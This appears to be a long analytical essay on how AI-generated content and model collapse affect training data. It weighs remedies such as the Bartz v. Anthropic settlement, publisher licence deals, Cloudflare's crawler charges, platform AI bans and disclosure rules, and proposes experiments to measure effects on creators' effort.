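Synthetic data works best when something other than another model can check it. An AI system can attempt a thousand proofs and keep the 50 that a proof checker accepts, or write code and keep what passes the tests. Training on the outputs that pass adds correct material that no person had to write. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that most remedies for collapse assume that the developer can control how the data enters training, knows which model produced it, or has correct answers to compare it with. Someone who downloads unlabelled web pages often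 has none of these advantages.

Checking also guarantees only that an answer is correct. The 50 proofs add little variety if they all use the same method, and a program can pass its tests but still be needlessly hard to understand.

### Where fresh human data still matters

Keeping old data preserves variety but doesn't provide information about recent events. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models get steadily worse at handling text the further it is in time from their training data. The decline is greater when models trained on older text handle newer text than the reverse. A model can look up recent events on the web, but only if someone has reported them. Software has a similar problem now that programmers post so few new questions on Stack Overflow.

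Local knowledge may be especially vulnerable. In Visokay and colleagues' sample, AI text is most common on the least central sites. These include the sites of small businesses and local clubs, as well as personal pages, which are often the only written source on their subject. If a roofer asks an AI system to write a page about local building rules, the page may give general advice and leave out what the roofer knows. A model trained on the page can't learn those details from other pages, because nobody else wrote them down.

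Taste is different because it has no correct answer to check against. Developers need to know which stories people finish and which pictures they hang up, and those preferences change, partly in response to AI. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) found that among artworks made with image generators, the most novel became more novel over time while average novelty fell. A developer who sampled only typical works would miss the ones most likely to show how taste will change.

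Even new human work may add little to the shared data if its creators all rely on the same AI tools, as in the "curse of precision" that Dai and colleagues describe.

### Training the same model on different pools

A developer could measure each kind of damage by training copies of one model on different versions of the 2026 web. The first copy would get the web as it is. For the second, the developer would replace pages containing AI text with human pages on the same subjects. The third would also get pages from sites that block crawlers, with the owners' permission. The fourth would get the web without a random half of the human work published since 2022. Every copy would train for the same length of time on the same amount of text.

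The human-written pages would have to come from writers who could prove how they worked, for instance with saved drafts, because AI detectors make too many mistakes. Removing work at random would also understate the harm if creators with unusual knowledge stop first. The developer could test this by removing the work of particular groups, such as local reporters or the photographers who left Unsplash.

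Standard exams would miss most of what matters here. Instead, residents of a few hundred towns could write questions about things they had seen for themselves, and readers could judge stories without knowing which copy of the model wrote them. The developer should run these tests both without and with web search, since search might make up for gaps in training or return the same poor pages.

The experiment would have to run for at least four or five rounds, because collapse builds up over generations. In each round, every copy would write part of its successor's training data, alongside new human work. The developer could then work out how much more computing a copy trained on each damaged pool would need to match one trained on the undamaged pool. That amount would be a rough measure of what the missing human work was worth.

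## Do the remedies in use bring effort back?

AI firms have begun to pay for some creative work, and some art sites have begun to restrict AI. These measures strengthen creators' incentive to make new work if they raise what creators earn from it, but not if they only bring in money for existing work. In the simple model where effort equals the return per unit of effort, imitation that takes 40% of the return cuts effort from 1 to 0.6 and the creator's net gain from 0.50 to 0.18. A lump sum of 0.32 would restore the net gain, but effort would stay at 0.6 because the creator gets the money regardless of effort. A payment of 0.4 for each new unit of effort would restore both.

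The model leaves out the time that a lump sum could free up for a creator. A novelist who receives $30,000 might leave her day job for a few months to write, or she might take a long holiday.

### The Anthropic settlement

The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* pays the same amount for every book claimed. Rights holders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The first instalment is $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Each book should therefore eventually bring in about $3,150. Anthropic must make its final deposit within 30 days of its November stock market listing, and the rest is due after that.

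Individual authors do receive this money. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan has been paid. Self-published authors keep the whole sum, while those whose book still has a publisher get half by default, or about $1,575. *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (Authors Guild, 2026) reports that the judge also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.56 million. That left almost $200 more for each claimed book.

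Some authors missed out on settlement money because nobody had registered their books with the US Copyright Office in time. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author whose publisher failed to register three books but still gets half the money for two others. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for such failures.

The settlement does almost nothing to increase what authors earn from new books. It covers only books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022, so a book written now earns nothing from it. It also pays the same amount for a novel that took seven years to write as for a hastily compiled guide. Anthropic says that none of its commercially released models trained on the pirated files, so by its account the payment is a penalty for piracy rather than a fee for training.

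Authors may still hope for similar payments, since they keep the right to sue over AI output and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. But a 10% chance of another $1,575 would be worth less than $160, which is very little for a book that takes two years to write. Under the ruling in the same case, an AI firm can also avoid such claims by buying a copy of the book.

No study has measured whether the settlement changed how much authors write. Researchers could test this by comparing authors whose publishers registered their books with similar authors whose publishers forgot to, and following both groups' working hours and next books. Most authors would have received too little to change their plans, so the comparison would be most informative for those with many eligible titles. A novelist with 20 eligible titles, for example, would get about $31,500.

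### Licence deals

Large publishers earn far more than this from licences. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. People Inc., a magazine and website publisher, had $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Meta and Apple News contributed significantly, but the company did not say how much of the total came from AI.

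People Inc.'s chief innovation officer called its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". While such a deal lasts, Meta pays nothing extra for another investigation or a better recipe. Dai and colleagues propose a tariff with both a fixed sum and a unit price that encourages effort, but this deal has only the fixed sum.

However, the need to renew licensing deals gives publishers some incentive to keep reporting. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes Rob Kelly's log of deals, in which training is becoming less prominent. Publishers increasingly get paid for material that chatbots use in their answers, and much of that material is valuable because it is current. Meta, for instance, is taking its AI assistant to more countries, where people ask it about local news, sports and politics. A newspaper that stopped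 reporting would have little to sell when its contract ran out.

This incentive applies to the publisher, while a reporter on a fixed salary earns the same however often a chatbot uses her story. She benefits only if her employer spends the money from a deal on higher pay or reporting instead of debts or dividends. Meta's partners have disclosed little about how their deals work.

Small publishers and independent creators are less likely to get a licensing deal. *Generative AI, online platforms and compensation for content* (Paris and Benghozi, 2025) compares them to a musician on Spotify. If Spotify removes a song, the musician may lose a lot of income, while Spotify loses a few subscribers at most. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, considers News Corp's agreement with OpenAI an exception. He says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing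 industry* (2026) that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". Some publishers have got a deal by suing first, but few freelance illustrators can afford to do that. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement.

### Charging crawlers

Cloudflare is trying to help sites that are too small to negotiate with AI firms get paid. It announced that, starting on 15 September 2026, it would block AI training crawlers by default on pages that carry advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). A block earns a site nothing by itself, but it gives AI firms a reason to pay for access.

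Cloudflare is also testing two kinds of charges. Its Monetization Gateway lets site owners set a price for web pages, datasets and other resources, which AI agents pay for each request (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). By October this was in a closed beta, a trial for invited users (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). Under the other scheme, Pay Per Use, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher (Cloudflare, 2026, *Pay Per Use*).

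Of the payments now in use or on trial, a charge per use comes closest to rewarding the next work, because a new article can start earning as soon as AI systems use it. Whether the charge restores the lost reward depends on the price. Suppose a page earns 2 cents in advertising per visit, and AI answers take away 40 of every 100 visits, so it loses 80 cents. If AI firms use the page in 100 answers, they would have to pay 0.8 cents per use to make up for the loss. If they reported only half of those uses, they would have to pay 1.6 cents per reported use.

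Under-reporting is a serious risk because AI firms pay less when they report less use. Payment per use can also reward free-riding. If a chatbot draws on a rewritten version of a local newspaper's scoop, the site that rewrote it collects the money.

Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI already pays for hints to its crawler about when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). If that money reached site owners, it would reward them for keeping pages up to date, but also for making trivial daily edits.

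Bloggers who own their sites would receive these payments directly, but freelancers who sold an article for a fixed fee would receive them only if their contracts said so. These schemes are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on creators' effort.

### Opt-outs and paid tiers

An opt-out mainly protects future work, since AI firms can keep the copies they already have. But creators earn nothing by opting out, and one creator's refusal barely weakens the AI systems that compete with them. Opt-outs are most likely to raise effort among creators who dislike having their work used for training.

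After KitBash bought the art portfolio site ArtStation from Epic Games, the site marked all new and existing uploads as unavailable for AI training unless the artist chooses otherwise, Creative Bloq reports. DeviantArt's original default was the opposite. ArtStation is also working with Cloudflare to block AI crawlers. Nobody has measured whether ArtStation's policy brings artists back.

People can still look at and learn from the pictures on ArtStation, and search engines can still index them. A paid tier that prohibits training, such as Unsplash+, removes work from more of the shared data. If a photographer puts a picture there instead of on the free site, a teacher who wants a free photograph for a worksheet cannot use it either.

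Photographers in the Unsplash dataset were about three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, but that ratio is of little use for estimating how much work moved there. If 1% of unaffected photographers joined, 3% of affected ones did, and only about 170 of the 8,298 affected users joined because of the dataset. If the figures were 10% and 30%, the number would be about 1,660. Unsplash+ also both bans AI training and pays photographers, so it is unclear from the difference in joining rates which of the two attracted people.

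It also doesn't show that photographers went back to working as hard as before. To find out, researchers would have to count new pictures on Unsplash+ and ask photographers how long they spent on them. Esade reports no significant change in affected photographers' activity on Instagram, so there is no sign that they posted their pictures there instead.

### Bans and upload limits

The best evidence that a remedy changed creators' behaviour is the rise in activity on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* attributes this rise, like the fall on Lofter, mainly to the signal the policy sent and less to enforcement of the ban. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* also says that what platforms say about credit, pay and the role of human creators can influence who stays.

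A ban on AI pictures doesn't pay artists, but it can raise the reward for their next picture if they expect more people to see it. The increase in activity doesn't necessarily mean they worked harder, since some may have posted pictures they already had or moved from other sites. If artists were responding mainly to the ban as a signal, the effect could also fade once they noticed AI pictures getting past it.

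A ban also removes pictures that viewers like, as the bookmarks for AI illustrations on Pixiv showed. ArtStation has not banned AI art, and points out that artists use AI in many ways. It acknowledges that its AI label and filters haven't stopped AI work from burying human portfolios, and it is developing better search tools.

An upload limit would reduce the amount of AI work without removing it all. Newcomers to Pixiv who used AI uploaded about 15 illustrations a month, so a limit of five a month would cut their uploads by at least two thirds and leave most established illustrators unaffected. But it would also restrict the most prolific human artists, who had already cut back the most, and people could get around it by opening more accounts. Amazon's self-publishing service has a daily limit, but no study has tested whether it leads human authors to put more effort into their books.

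### When creators admit to using AI

Labels depend on creators being honest about their use of AI, or on software that can detect it. Meta and YouTube require creators to label some AI-made material, while several other large platforms have no such rule. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model what creators do when a platform requires disclosure but can't detect every violation.

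A handmade work has a quality of 1 and costs *c* to make. An AI-made work has a quality of *v* and costs only δ*c*, where δ is below 1. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue. If a work carries an AI label, its audience values it at a fraction *f* of its quality, and *f* varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators. The platform's detector is right with probability β. When it catches a creator hiding AI use, the audience discounts the work further, by a factor *k*, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. The creator's payoff is

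- 1 − *r* − *c* for working by hand
- (1 − *r*)*fv* − δ*c* for using AI and disclosing it
- (1 − *r*)[β(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − β)*v*] − δ*c* for using AI and hiding it

The table shows what creators choose when AI work is as good as handmade work and costs half as much. The other values come from the paper's illustrations: a platform share of 30%, a handmade cost of 0.5, a detector that is right 60% of the time, and a *k* of 0.8. Penalties are a percentage of the revenue from a handmade work.

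| Rule | Work by hand | Use AI without disclosing | Use AI and disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only, no duty to disclose | 40% | 60% | – |
| Duty to disclose, no penalty | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Duty to disclose, 5% penalty | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Duty to disclose, 11% penalty | 64% | 0% | 36% |

Without a penalty, creators disclose their use of AI only if their audience values labelled AI work at 77% or more of its quality. A maker of background music might disclose it readily, while a portrait painter would lose more by disclosing.

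The rule leads more people to work by hand only by making AI less attractive. The payoff from working by hand is 0.20 in every row, because works in the model don't compete for attention. With the highest penalty, creators' total profit is about 11% lower than with no duty to disclose, and Wu and colleagues prove that a disclosure rule always lowers this total in their model. On a real site, artists who work by hand might gain some of the audience that AI users lose.

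Platforms may also have little reason to keep the rule as AI improves. In the model, a platform requires disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both moderate. When AI work is very good, the platform does best without a penalty. With the settings in the table and no penalty, nobody works by hand once AI work is about 1.6 times as good as handmade work.

Detection errors could make the rule harm the artists it should protect. Wu and colleagues assume that artists whose handmade work is wrongly flagged can always appeal successfully without any loss. Consider an artist whose audience values labelled work at only 30% of its quality, under the 11% penalty. She earns 0.20 by hand and 0.08 by hiding AI use, so she works by hand. If she couldn't appeal the 40% of her handmade work that the detector wrongly flags, her payoff from working by hand would fall to −0.04. She would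 then do better to use AI and hide it.

If the detector were right 95% of the time, she would earn 0.17 working by hand, even without appeals, and would lose money by hiding AI use. Some newer text detectors may be accurate enough, since Pangram's detector flagged almost no books from before 2023. But drawings that an artist finished by hand over an AI sketch are harder to judge, and a site that can't judge them reliably needs cheap, fast appeals.

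### A rollout that could measure effort

No published study has measured how any of these remedies affects the time creators spend on a work. Cloudflare could measure this for payment per use by introducing it gradually. It could recruit several hundred small sites whose owners do their own writing, divide them at random into eight groups, and let one group join every three months.

Researchers would compare each group that joined with groups still waiting. They shouldn't use groups already receiving payments. Suppose payment leads writers to work one extra hour a week in their first quarter of payment and two in their second. If a second group joins one quarter after the first, both groups' weekly hours rise by one that quarter. Subtracting one change from the other would wrongly suggest that payment had no effect.

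Within each group, half the sites should receive money only for AI use of new articles. The other half should receive a fixed sum of about the same size, based on articles they published before the trial. If writers at the first half worked more than writers at the second, the reward for new work would be increasing effort. If both worked more than writers at the sites still waiting, the extra income would be increasing effort too, perhaps because writers could turn down other jobs.

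Writers would record their hours and their spending on travel, documents and interviews. Readers who didn't know which sites were paid would rate the articles. Researchers would also need to count work kept behind a paywall, since a payment might persuade writers to publish finished work openly but not to produce more.

Groups should consist of sites on different subjects, so that a paid gardening site doesn't take its audience from an unpaid one. Sites shouldn't know their joining date far in advance, or some would hold back their best articles until the payments began. Cloudflare would also have to guarantee the payments for several years, because few people would start a long investigation for money that might stop before they finished.
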